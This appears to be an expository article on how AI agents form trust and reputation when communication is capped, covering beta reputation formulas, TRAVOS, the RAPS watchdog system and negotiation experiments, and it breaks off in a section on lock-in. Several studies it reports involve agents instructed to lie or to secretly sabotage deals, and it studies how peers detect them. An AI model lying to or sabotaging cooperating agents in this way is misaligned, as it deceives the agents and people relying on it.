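# Trust and reputation among AI agents with capped communication

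## Agents, social dilemmas and limits on communication

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions. When agents work or trade with one another, each must decide which others to trust, often with little evidence. Researchers study how agents form these judgements, how they pass them on, and what kinds of groups result. They take their games from economics and evolutionary biology, their measures of group structure from network science, and much of their vocabulary from older work on online marketplaces, where buyers rate sellers they have never met.

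This literature covers two kinds of agent. In an LLM agent, a large language model (a system trained to continue text) chooses the actions and messages, usually with some memory of earlier events. A learning agent uses reinforcement learning, which means it adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Learning agents typically store trust as a number and update it with a formula. An LLM agent can do the same, but it can also read a record of past dealings and judge whom to trust without a written rule.

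LLM agents already meet repeatedly outside the laboratory. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents share a group chat, email and documents for eight hours a day. Commerce between agents is more speculative. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine a robot that pays a second robot to do a nearby job, while a third agent sells the second robot information about whether the price is fair. They also imagine two personal assistants that want the same holiday flat, one of which gives way and is compensated by the other. In each case, an agent needs some idea of whether its counterpart will do what it agreed to do.

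In a small example, twenty agents, numbered 1 to 20, interact over many rounds. In each round, every agent has a task that another agent's help would make easier, and it may send one query to one other agent of its choice. A query is a request for help, information, or an opinion of a third agent. The recipient can do the work of answering well or send back nothing useful. At the start, no agent knows which others are reliable.

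Twenty agents form 20 × 19 = 380 possible sender–recipient pairs, and one round uses at most 20 of them. An agent needs 19 rounds to try every other agent once, and then has only one observation of each. If it spends those 19 queries on one partner instead, it knows that partner well but has no experience of help from the other 18. It learns little about who gives help from the queries it receives, since those only show who wants help.

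### Why defection wins a single encounter

The simplest model of such a request is the donation game. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) uses a version with one donor and one recipient. If the donor cooperates, it incurs a cost $c$ and the recipient gains a benefit $b$, with $b > c > 0$. If the donor defects, neither payoff changes. Cooperation therefore raises the pair's joint payoff by $b - c$ but lowers the donor's own payoff by $c$. A donor that cares only about its own payoff will defect if no one will later repay or punish its choice.

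Let both agents be donor and recipient at once and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each $b - c$ and mutual defection gives each 0. A lone defector collects $b$, and the agent that helped it is left with $-c$. Take $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, then add 1 to every payoff so that none is negative, which alters no comparison between them. The result is the set of payoffs that Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, uses:

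| Payoff to this agent | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| This agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| This agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Against a cooperator, defection earns 3 and cooperation earns 2; against a defector, they earn 1 and 0. Defection is therefore dominant, meaning that it earns more whatever the other agent does. The difference is always one unit, the cost $c$ that a defector avoids. If both agents defect, they earn 1 each, though they would each earn 2 if both cooperated. Neither can do better by changing only its own choice, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium. Situations with this gap between individual and joint interest are called social dilemmas.

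The dilemma remains in larger groups. In Wu's group version, an agent picks one action, plays it against every other member of its group, and receives the average payoff. Defection earns more than cooperation against each member, so it also earns more on average.

Future interactions can give an agent a reason to cooperate. Suppose its partner cooperates until the agent first defects, and never again after that. The agent earns 2 a round by cooperating. If it defects, it earns 3 once and 1 in every later round, so one later round cancels the gain and a second turns it into a loss. This deters defection only if the partner remembers it, or if word of it reaches someone else who can refuse to help the agent. Both conditions depend on information, so limits on communication directly affect them.

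### Trust, reputation and two kinds of reciprocity

In this literature, trust usually means one agent's estimate of how another will behave. In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang follows the sociologist Diego Gambetta in defining it as the subjective probability that another party will perform an action on which one's own welfare depends. Jøsang separates this estimate from the decision to rely on someone. A person may refuse to climb down a worn rope in a fire drill but use it in a real fire, even though their opinion of the rope has not changed. Similarly, agent 4 may think there is only a 60 per cent chance that agent 9 will give a useful answer, but query it anyway because the alternatives look worse.

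Reputation is an assessment of an agent that others share or can look up. Trust can differ from reputation, as in Jøsang's sentence "I trust you despite your bad reputation", which makes sense when the speaker has private experience that the public record lacks.

That private experience is first-hand evidence, which is what an agent observed itself. Second-hand evidence is what others reported to it. Much of it is gossip, which is communication about the conduct of an agent who is not part of the exchange. Jøsang holds that personal experience usually carries more weight, and that agents should pass on only opinions based on it. Otherwise agent 3's doubts about agent 9 can reach agent 5 and come back to agent 3 looking like independent confirmation.

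Direct reciprocity means helping those who have helped you, which requires the same pair to meet again. Indirect reciprocity means helping those known to have helped others, so agents need a way to learn how others have behaved. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) describes the helper's motive as raising the chance that someone else will help them later.

Researchers can separate direct reciprocity from reputation by controlling who meets whom. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), no pair of agents meets more than once, so no agent can return a favour to the one that did it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) defines its donation game both with pairs that recur and with pairs that meet exactly once. The twenty agents in the example have partner selection, the freedom to choose whom to interact with as distinct from how to treat them, so their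 choices determine how much they use each mechanism. An agent that always queries the same partner can rely on direct reciprocity, while one that queries 19 strangers in 19 rounds has no shared past with any of them and must rely on reputation.

### Kinds of cap

A cap is a limit that an agent cannot exceed. In the running example, it applies to queries sent but not to queries received, so if every other agent comes to think well of agent 7, that agent can receive nineteen queries in one round. *TodyComm* (2026), a method for deciding which agents in a team should talk, therefore treats sending and receiving separately and tests budgets of one or two messages per agent.

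A cap can also limit how many messages an agent reads. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues, 2026) treats reading as scarcer than delivery. In its model, messages wait in a queue and an agent can read only a fixed number at each step. The model also caps the agent's memory, measured in tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. A reading cap may prevent agent 4 from ever seeing the warning about agent 9, while a memory cap may mean that it sees the warning in round 3 but has lost it by round 30.

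Other caps limit how many peers agents can observe. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, cap the number of observation links in a group. Each link shows one agent the past actions of another, but never its payoffs. Unlike an agent answering a query, an observed agent cannot refuse, flatter or lie.

The last kind of cap limits helpful acts. If an agent can grant only one request a round and all nineteen other agents ask agent 7, it must turn away eighteen of them, and they may take it for a defector. This cap also slows the spread of knowledge. Suppose only agent 1 knows a fact and each agent can answer one query a round. The number of agents who know the fact can at most double each round, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and finally 20, so it takes at least five rounds for everyone to learn it. With no limit on answers, one round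 would be enough if the other nineteen all knew to ask agent 1.

The period a cap covers also matters. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) combines a limit on how many neighbours each agent hears in a round with a budget for total messages across the discussion. An agent loses any part of a per-round allowance it does not use, but it can use much of a total budget early. For example, an agent with 30 queries for the game and no per-round limit could test all nineteen others at once and keep eleven queries for later.

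An agent that faces a price on messages can always send one more if it expects the answer to be worth the money, and a rich agent can send many. Under a cap, an agent that asks agent 7 gives up asking agent 12 that round, however valuable both answers would be. A system can use both a price and a cap. Sreedhar and colleagues let a sender attach a deposit to move its message up the recipient's queue. The sender gets the deposit back if the recipient reads and answers the message, and loses it otherwise. The deposit puts a price on attention but doesn't change how many messages the recipient can read.

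Delayed information describes the past, and an agent that was reliable ten rounds ago may have changed since. But a delay does not cap communication, because it limits neither the number of messages nor the money spent on them. A limit is a cap only if the surrounding program enforces it, since a model can ignore a request for brevity in its instructions. *POIROT* (2026), in which agents investigate their own group's failures, gives each agent eight calls to its language model. If an agent has not voted after those calls, the program instructs it to vote immediately.

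### Why caps arise in practice

The most obvious reason to cap communication is cost, since operators pay for the tokens that models read and write. If each of $n$ agents writes to every other, a round takes $n(n-1)$ messages, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the traffic. Twenty agents send 380 messages per round, and forty send 1,560.

The context window, the amount of text a language model can take into account at once, also limits communication. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a window of 65,536 tokens in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. At 200 tokens a message, an agent that hears from all nineteen others takes in 3,800 tokens a round and fills the window in about 17 rounds, even if the window holds nothing else. If the agent receives only one message a round, the window lasts more than 300 rounds.

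Operators work around the limit with memory files and summaries, which lose some information. Kozobarich reports that agents in the AI Village stop after 40 actions to decide what to add to their memory files, and condense the files when they grow too long. Summaries tend to keep conclusions but drop the uncertainty behind them. An agent may shorten "agent 9 answered late once, in round 3" to "agent 9 is unreliable", and later decisions about whether to trust agent 9 may rest on the shorter version.

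Companies that sell access to models commonly set rate limits, which restrict how many requests a customer can make per minute. Designers also set rate limits to stop agents consulting one another forever, which is the stated purpose of the limit in *POIROT*. Physical networks limit communication too. *CommCP* (2026), a study of cooperating agents, lists bandwidth limits and delays among the usual drawbacks of decentralised communication.

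Privacy restricts observation in particular. Ilami and Heydari list privacy, bandwidth and attention among the resources that observation uses up. A company whose agent buys from several suppliers has good reason to hide most of those dealings from the suppliers' agents, even if showing them would take no bandwidth or attention. Helpful acts are often limited without anyone imposing a limit. For example, Tomašev and colleagues point out that a robot can be in only one place at a time.

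### Cliques, defection and bottlenecks, and how to measure them

When agents can make only a few contacts, they may keep to small groups, stop helping, or leave evidence where no one can use it.

A clique, loosely, is a small set of agents who deal mostly with one another. Graph theory has a stricter sense, a set in which every member has a link to every other. For the loose sense the usual measure is modularity. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, starts from the observation that few links between groups prove little by themselves, since chance alone may produce few. Modularity therefore takes the share of links that fall inside groups and subtracts the share one would expect if links fell at random while every agent kept its number of links. In symbols,

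$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{ij}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the number of links, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if agents $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 otherwise, $k_i$ is the number of links agent $i$ has, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the two belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. If the twenty agents split into four groups of five with equal numbers of links and none between groups, all links are internal where chance predicts a quarter, and $Q$ is 0.75. Sparse networks need care. A search for the best division will find some apparent grouping even among random links, so the fair comparison is with random networks of the same size.

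Reciprocity, as a network measure, is the share of directed links that the other side returns. It too needs a baseline. Garlaschelli and Loffredo, in *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed networks*, compare the raw share $r$ with the link density $\bar{a}$, the fraction of possible links that exist, because in a random network a link comes back exactly that often:

$$\rho = \frac{r - \bar{a}}{1 - \bar{a}}.$$

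One round of the example has a density of 20/380, or about 0.05. If 8 of the 20 queries belong to mutual pairs, $r$ is 0.4 and $\rho$ is about 0.37, far above chance. The measure shows only that queries went both ways. We would also need to know what the replies contained and who helped first to tell whether agents returned favours.

Assortativity measures the tendency of similar agents to link to each other. Newman's *Assortative mixing in networks* defines it as the correlation between the numbers of links held by the agents at the two ends of a link. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that well-connected agents tend to link to other well-connected agents. Newman's *Mixing patterns in networks* explains how the idea extends to any trait, so it can also be used to measure whether cooperators link to one another. For a trait with categories, *Multiscale mixing patterns in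 networks* (2017) treats the categories as groups and divides modularity by its largest possible value to get the coefficient. Suppose half of all link ends belong to cooperators and half to defectors, and 80 per cent of links join agents of the same type. Chance predicts 50 per cent, so modularity is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Its largest possible value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so assortativity is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

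All these numbers depend on what counts as a link. Alisch and colleagues count two agents as in contact even if one has only read the other's post, and they compute reciprocity separately, using direct messages. Networks of queries, of answers and of useful answers may look quite different for the same twenty agents.

Defection is easier to count, as the share of occasions on which an agent could have helped but did not. When helpful acts are capped, an agent that has used up its allowance can no longer help, so it is not defecting. Average payoffs provide a check on the count. With the payoffs in the table above, the average per agent is 1 plus the fraction of choices that are cooperative, so an average of 1.6 means 60 per cent cooperation. When helping means sharing information, an observer also has to know what the agent knew, since an agent may be silent because it has nothing to share.

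An information bottleneck is a point where evidence held by some agents fails to reach others who need it. One measure is reach, the share of the agents who need a fact that have it by a given round. Another, used in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), compares what agents pass on with a complete collection of the facts, delivered without a cap. If a group decides correctly 90 per cent of the time with every fact and 60 per cent with the facts its members actually sent, communication accounts for the 30-point difference. If the group does no better with every fact, better communication will not help, and the problem is how it reasons.

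## Updating trust from a few observations

Suppose agent 4 has queried agent 9 three times and received two useful answers. Before it uses a fourth query, it needs to estimate how likely the next answer is to be useful. A common method is the beta reputation system, which *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed for online commerce.

### The beta reputation system

The system sorts each outcome into good or bad and assumes that agent 9 has a fixed but unknown probability $p$ of producing a good one. The starting belief, or prior, makes every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $s$ good outcomes and $f$ bad ones, Bayes' rule turns this flat prior into a beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of $p$ whose height is proportional to $p^s(1-p)^f$. Trust is the mean of that curve:

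$$T = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

Agent 9 has given two good answers and one bad one, so its trust score is 3/5, or 0.6. An agent with no record gets 1/2. The formula treats every agent as if it had started with one success and one failure, so a single good answer raises a new agent's trust only to 2/3, and a single bad one lowers it only to 1/3.

The mean does not show how much evidence lies behind it. The variance of the curve does:

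$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{(s+1)(f+1)}{(s+f+2)^2\,(s+f+3)}.$$

One good and one bad answer give a trust of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.22. Ten of each also give 0.5, but the standard deviation falls to 0.10. An agent that sends one query to each of 19 strangers ends with a trust of 0.67 after a good answer and 0.33 after a bad one, with a standard deviation of 0.24 in both cases. If it sends all 19 to one partner and every answer is good, its trust in that partner is 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

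Jøsang and Ismail let an agent record a half-satisfactory exchange as 0.5 good and 0.5 bad, and give valuable transactions more weight than trivial ones. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) gives a general form that also lets the prior vary. The agent starts from any two positive numbers and adds its counts of good and bad outcomes to them. An agent with reason to think that most others are reliable might start from 8 and 2, which gives a trust of 0.8. One bad answer then lowers trust to 0.73, compared with 0.33 under the flat prior. The choice of prior hardly matters after a hundred observations, but an agent under a tight cap may never observe anyone that many times.

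### How many observations separate two partners

Suppose agent 4 knows that reliable partners give good answers 90 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 50 per cent, and it assigns equal probability to each type. A good answer is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable from a reliable partner as from an unreliable one, and a bad answer is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as probable. By Bayes' rule, each good answer therefore multiplies the odds that the partner is reliable by 1.8, and each bad answer multiplies them by 0.2. Agent 4's target is odds of 19 to 1, or a 95 per cent probability that the partner is reliable.

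Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the partner really is reliable, each observation adds on average

$$0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368.$$

The target is $\ln 19 \approx 2.944$, and 2.944/0.368 is 8.0, so it takes about eight observations on average.

The number of observations needed varies a good deal between runs. Five good answers in a row bring the odds to 18.9 to 1, just short of the 19 to 1 target, so an agent needs at least six to confirm that a partner is reliable. A reliable partner gives six good answers in a row 53 per cent of the time. One bad answer cancels almost three good ones and raises the minimum to nine observations. An agent that stops as soon as it passes 19 to 1 needs slightly more than nine on average, because the evidence comes in whole steps and usually overshoots the target. Unreliable partners are quicker to identify,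 since about six observations bring the odds to 19 to 1 against them.

The number of observations needed also depends heavily on how different the two types are. By the same calculation, telling a 90 per cent partner from an 80 per cent one takes about eighty observations. Even in the easy case, observing each of the nineteen other agents eight times takes 152 queries, or 152 rounds if the cap is one query a round, so choosing whom to observe next is a problem of its own.

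### Forgetting old evidence

These calculations assume that a partner's behaviour never changes. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) call the beta model static for this reason. Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. When new feedback arrives, the agent multiplies its old counts by $\lambda$ before adding the new ones:

$$s \leftarrow \lambda s + s_{\text{new}}, \qquad f \leftarrow \lambda f + f_{\text{new}}.$$

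With $\lambda = 1$ the agent forgets nothing. With $\lambda = 0$ it counts only the latest outcome, so trust can never exceed 2/3. At 0.9, the total evidence stays below 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 observations, so trust in a perfect partner approaches 11/12, about 0.92, but the agent notices changes sooner than it would without forgetting. If a partner gives 25 good answers and then only bad ones, trust falls below 0.5 after seven bad answers, compared with 26 without forgetting.

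Jøsang and Ismail apply the factor once per piece of feedback. A designer might instead apply it once per round, whether or not the agent observed anything, on the reasonable ground that partners can change while no one is looking. Combined with a cap on queries, this has a drastic effect. Suppose the factor is 0.9 a round and agent 4 observes agent 9 once every 20 rounds. Between observations the old evidence shrinks to $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ of its size. If every answer is good, the evidence just after an observation can never exceed

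$$1 + 0.12 + 0.12^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9^{20}} \approx 1.14,$$

and trust can never exceed (1.14 + 1)/(1.14 + 2), or about 0.68. Just before the next observation it has sunk back to 0.53. Agent 4 could deal with a flawless partner for thousands of rounds and never trust it noticeably more than it did after the first good answer. An agent that rotates through all nineteen others sees each of them once in 19 rounds, so it is in almost exactly this position. To keep about ten observations' worth of evidence at that pace, the factor would have to be roughly 0.995 a round.

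### Second-hand reports and TRAVOS

Reports let an agent learn more from a small allowance of queries. One question to agent 3 may give agent 4 the results of eight dealings with agent 9. The simplest approach is for agent 4 to add agent 3's counts to its own. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005), in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, name two conditions under which the reported counts are as good as first-hand experience: agent 9 must behave the same way towards everyone, and agent 3 must report accurately. Agent 4 must also avoid counting the same dealings twice.

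Jøsang and Ismail discount a report according to the reporter's own record. If agent 4 credits the reporter with $s_R$ good outcomes and $f_R$ bad ones, and the reporter claims $s$ good outcomes from the target and $f$ bad ones, agent 4 counts only

$$s' = \frac{2 s_R\, s}{(f_R+2)(s+f+2)+2s_R}$$

good outcomes, and $f'$ bad ones by the same formula with $f$ in place of the $s$ on top. Suppose agent 3 has a record of three good outcomes and reports seven good answers and one bad from agent 9. Agent 4 then counts 1.6 good answers and 0.2 bad, and its trust in agent 9 is 0.68 where the undiscounted report would have made it 0.8. A report from a complete stranger counts for nothing. Exaggeration also gains little, since however many dealings agent 3 claims, the formula never credits it with more than $2s_R/(f_R+2)$, here three.

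This discount relies on the reporter's general reputation, but an agent that does its own work well may still be a poor or dishonest judge of others. TRAVOS, the model that Teacy and colleagues propose, instead rates reporters by how accurate their past reports turned out to be. In TRAVOS, an agent also computes its confidence, the probability that the partner's true reliability lies within some margin of its estimate, and asks for reports only if confidence is below a threshold. With a margin of 0.1, confidence in an estimate about a stranger is 0.20, and one good answer raises it only to 0.27. An agent with few observations will therefore almost always have reason to ask.

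To judge agent 3 as a reporter, agent 4 divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals, say five of equal width. If agent 3's report implies a reliability of 0.83, agent 4 looks up every earlier time agent 3 gave it an opinion between 0.8 and 1, and counts the outcomes of the dealings that followed. It builds a beta distribution from those counts. The share of the distribution that falls between 0.8 and 1 is the estimated probability $\rho$ that the report is accurate. Agent 4 then moves the report's mean towards 0.5, the value that represents ignorance, keeping only the fraction $\rho$ of the original distance. It moves the standard deviation towards its value under ignorance in the same way.

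Suppose agent 3 reports nine good answers and one bad. If agent 4 has never checked agent 3's opinions, $\rho$ is 0.2 and the ten reported dealings count as only 0.9 of a dealing. If ten earlier opinions in the same interval led to nine good outcomes, $\rho$ is 0.68 and the ten dealings count as about 4.5.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated marketplace where a consumer estimated the reliability of 101 providers with help from 20 reporters. A formula computed trust, the consumer did not choose partners, and the experimenters set the number of past dealings without capping communication. When some or all reporters lied, TRAVOS's errors were equal to or smaller than those of a version of the beta system that ignores opinions far from the average, and TRAVOS improved as it checked more reports. But it learned slowly. With half the reporters lying and ten past interactions with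 each reporter, combining reports with direct experience for a time gave worse estimates than direct experience alone, a problem that disappeared at twenty interactions. An agent with one query a round and nineteen possible reporters would need 380 rounds to reach twenty interactions with each. Liu likewise notes that TRAVOS needs a long shared history with each reporter, and that it gives old reports as much weight as new ones.

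### RAPS: a reputation layer for LLM agents

LLM agents produce text, so something has to judge each output good or bad before a formula can count it. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAPS, a system for teams of agents that solve problems together, in which a language model makes that judgement. Each agent has a "watchdog", a call to the model that marks a peer's output 0 if it is useful and consistent with the context, and 1 if it contains misbehaviour such as a factual error. A beta formula turns these marks into a rating that estimates the probability of misbehaviour, so lower is better. An agent forwards messages only to peers rated below 0.7.

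Each agent keeps separate ratings of a peer's work and of its honesty as a witness. It can ask a few others for their ratings of a peer, and it compares each answer with its own estimate. If the gap is large relative to the combined standard deviations, the report fails the test and counts against the witness. The agent adds accepted reports to its estimate at reduced weight. Because the test accounts for variance, a report that would fail against a confident estimate may pass when both sides have little evidence.

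RAPS uses a forgetting factor of 0.9 per observation and applies it to the imaginary starting counts as well. We calculated how scores would change on first-hand evidence alone. A newcomer's score starts at 0.5. One bad output raises it to 0.68, still below the threshold for exclusion. A second raises it to 0.77, and the agent stops sending it messages. A peer with a long clean record starts near 0 and would be excluded only after twelve bad outputs in a row. Records never grew that long in the main tests, which capped each task at five rounds of communication.

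Li and colleagues tested robustness on 153 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. They ran every agent on the same commercial model, which they do not name, and told some agents to lie. Software, rather than the agents, chose up to three recipients for each message by matching its content to the agents' roles and then filtering by reputation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

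| Truthful and lying agents | With reputation | Without reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| 4 and 1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| 3 and 2 | 84.3 | 69.3 |
| 2 and 3 | 83.0 | 33.3 |
| 5 and 5 | 86.3 | 53.6 |

The difference in the first row is two questions, too few to mean much. With three liars among five agents, the difference is about 76 questions. Much of that gain must come from the watchdog, since a count of bad outputs is only as accurate as the model's ability to recognise them. Recognising a bad answer to an exam question is easier than recognising a false delivery promise that no one can check until next week. Li and colleagues also acknowledge a cold-start problem, in which a liar's messages get through until the ratings have some evidence behind them.

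### Three ways to compute trust in a negotiation

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) compared a beta system with two methods that leave more of the calculation to the language model. In its game, five parties negotiate over a project that has five issues with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible deals. Each party has private scores for the options and a minimum score, which it gets if the talks fail. A deal passes if four of the five parties accept it. One party secretly wants no deal. Every game had at least seven deals that would have satisfied all four honest parties.

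The same five parties played 20 games in a row, and the experimenters ran each 20-game sequence ten times. A game lasted at most 15 rounds, so no party could make more than three proposals. Memory had the tightest cap, because transcripts did not carry over and an agent entered each new game with only four trust scores, one for each counterpart. Agents could propose and vote as they liked but could not choose their partners.

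After each game, the agents updated their scores in one of three ways:

- In the beta system, the model counted events such as a kept commitment or an unexplained reversal, and ordinary code computed trust. Each game added at most one unit of evidence, with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
- With the rubric, the model scored each party on five set measures, such as how often its rejection sank a deal that was one vote short. It chose the weights and did the arithmetic itself.
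- In free-form judgement, the model picked its own criteria and reported a number.

Sarker and colleagues focused on two models in reasoning mode, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, reached agreement in over 94 per cent of games without trust scores, which left little room for improvement.

Free-form judgement, the rubric and the beta system all exposed the saboteur quickly. With two hard bargainers among the honest parties, 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments in the fifth game ranked the saboteur strictly below every honest party. The best method depended on the model. Free-form judgement identified the saboteur in about 98 per cent of Gemini's assessments but only 75 to 89 per cent of Grok's. The rubric worked better with Grok, at 95 to 97 per cent, than with Gemini, at 74 to 77 per cent. The beta system stayed between 89 and 96 per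 cent for both, which makes it the safest choice for someone who has not tested the model.

One problem with free-form judgement is that the agents meant different things by trust. In one condition, Grok agents assigned to be hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average trust score of 0.56, while those with a more accommodating role gave it 0.31. In their private notes, hard bargainers often read steady rejection as a sign of predictability, while accommodating agents read it as unwillingness to cooperate, which may explain the gap. A shared definition in the rubric or the beta system removed most of this difference.

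Honest parties' beta scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, but the saboteur's stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, about where a stranger starts, because the agents recorded far less negative evidence about it than positive evidence about the others. The saboteur was identifiable only because it ranked below the others. An agent with no one to compare it to would have had little reason to suspect it.

Sarker and colleagues also recomputed the beta scores with other forgetting factors. Averaged over all the models, detection was highest at a factor of 0.9 (91.0 per cent), compared with 89.8 per cent with no forgetting and 86.5 per cent at 0.5. The starting trust mattered more. Grok agents using free-form judgement detected the saboteur 14 percentage points more often when they began with a trust of 0.1 in everyone than with 0.9, though the rate of agreement did not clearly change.

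### Why accurate trust did not bring agreements

When agents received their trust scores with no advice on how to use them, no method significantly raised the rate of agreement. Sarker and colleagues then gave Grok agents the same scores with instructions on how to use trust in proposals and votes. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a deal, for groups with one hard bargainer and three accommodating parties. Without trust scores, 45.5% of these games ended in a deal.

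| Method | Scores only | Same scores, with instructions | Instructions from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta system | 35.5 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Rubric | 37.0 | 65.0 | 58.0 |
| Free-form | 45.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 |

The middle column separates the effect of using trust better from the effect of making it more accurate, and better use accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Sarker and colleagues call the loss from poor use of trust the trust–agreement gap. Instructions alone were not enough either. The same instructions produced agreement in 49.0 per cent of games when every score was fixed at 0.5, and in 55.5 per cent when scores were random.

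The voting rule explains these failures. A deal survives one rejection but not two, and the saboteur normally rejects, so any honest party can block a deal by rejecting it too. In groups with two hard bargainers, about 90 per cent of Gemini's failed games with trust scores included an honest proposal that was good enough for every honest party but that one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected. For Grok the share was up to 48 per cent. The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but its reasoning showed in only 0.8 per cent of cases that it realised its own vote would decide the outcome. Some agents reasoned instead that the deal would fail however they voted.

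The agents' prompts contributed to the size of this gap. Sarker and colleagues told hard bargainers to reject by default any deal that only just cleared their minimum, and to settle only if they had strong evidence that the others had no more to give. An agent following these instructions could trust a proposer completely and still hold out for more. The gap was smaller and statistically uncertain in groups with two hard bargainers.

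An agent's stated trust can differ from the trust it shows in its behaviour. Under free-form judgement, Gemini's scores were more accurate than Grok's, yet Gemini ignored or overrode them in 74 to 94 per cent of the votes where a hard bargainer blocked a deal. Grok did so in 10 to 16 per cent. Instructions did not significantly change Gemini's rate of agreement. In every condition, agents still accepted proposals more often from parties they trusted, by 9 to 40 percentage points. But measuring trust only by asking the models for scores would have shown Gemini to be the better judge without revealing that it used its judgement less.

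### Trust measured by checking

A measure based on behaviour avoids that problem. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures trust by how much an agent checks a teammate's work, since an agent that trusts a teammate verifies less. In the study, language models play a cooperative survival game in which a check uses up resources but acting on a wrong answer can be fatal. Checks are not capped, and each model decides when to make them, with no trust formula. The study compares each model with a memoryless version of itself. If the version with memory checks a teammate less often, the reduction must come from what it has learned about that teammate, not from its general level of caution.

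Four of six models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6) cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent when their teammate was always reliable. The other two, both smaller, changed little or not at all. Failures reversed the reduction. *Trust Between AI Agents* reports that some models then concentrated their checks on the teammate that had failed, while others grew more cautious towards the whole team. Under a cap on checks, caution towards the whole team would be less efficient, because it uses scarce checks on agents that have given no cause for doubt.

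Trust recovered more slowly than it formed, as it does under the beta rule. Under that rule, five good answers raise trust from 0.5 to 0.86, one bad answer lowers it to 0.75, and it takes six more good answers to return to 0.86. Slow recovery is therefore not evidence of irrationality by itself. Suspicion also lasted far longer after failures that came close together than after the same number spread out. A beta estimate without forgetting fits this result less well because it depends only on the totals and would be the same for both histories. A cluster may still deserve more suspicion if it suggests that the teammate has changed, a possibility that forgetting factors are meant to handle.

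Models that formed trust decided faster and earned more in this game, while persistent checking was associated with indecision rather than safety. However, this result comes from one environment with reliable teammates, and checking less would reduce earnings where partners are often wrong. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) applies a stricter test, comparing seven models with the best possible policy for relying on an imperfect partner. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to that policy. Others bought too much protection after one piece of bad news, or paid for tests whose results could not have improved their next decision. Some failed to learn from the free feedback that ordinary cooperation gave them. Giving the models the correct probabilities, which is the part of the task a beta formula can do, fixed some of these errors and caused new ones.

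## Spending a fixed number of queries

An agent with one query a round can return to a partner it knows, try a stranger, or ask one agent for its opinion of another. The known partner usually offers the most immediate help. Trying a stranger or asking for an opinion may improve later choices, but it uses the round's only query, so the agent gives up the help it could have had from the known partner.

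### The cost of knowing everyone

Working alone, agent 4 needs 19 × 8 = 152 rounds to observe every peer often enough to recognise the reliable ones. In a game of 200 rounds, it would have 48 left to use what it had learned.

The agents could share the work. Suppose agent 1 tests agent 2 eight times, agent 2 tests agent 3, and so on round the circle. After eight rounds, the group holds eight observations of every member. The time needed to spread them depends on how much fits into one answer:

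- If an answer can hold only a single outcome, such as "agent 9 answered well in round 3", a report is worth no more than a test. Agent 4 still needs 152 rounds.
- If an answer can hold one agent's full record of one other agent, agent 4 needs 18 more queries, one for each peer it has not tested. The total is 26 rounds.
- If an answer can hold everything the respondent has learned so far, the records each agent holds can double every round. Five rounds of sharing are then enough, and the total is 13.

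These totals assume that every agent does its share of the testing, reports honestly and believes the other agents' reports. Under Jøsang and Ismail's discount, a stranger's report has no weight, so pooling saves little time until agents have some experience of the reporters.

An agent that needs only one good partner can test strangers one at a time and stop at the first that passes. If half its peers are reliable, it will on average use about six queries to reject one unreliable peer and then about nine to confirm a reliable one. The total, about 15 queries, is a tenth of what it would need to assess every peer. But the agent will have no tested replacement if its partner gets worse.

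### Lock-in

An agent that always picks the partner with the highest current trust may never make those tests. Suppose agent 4 has a trust of 0.80 in agent 7 and a flat prior for everyone else, so each stranger starts at 0.50. After three good answers out of three, a stranger would only draw level, at 4/5. It needs a fourth to overtake, at 5/6. Under the flat prior, the probability of four good answers in a row is

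$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac34\times\frac45=\frac15.$$

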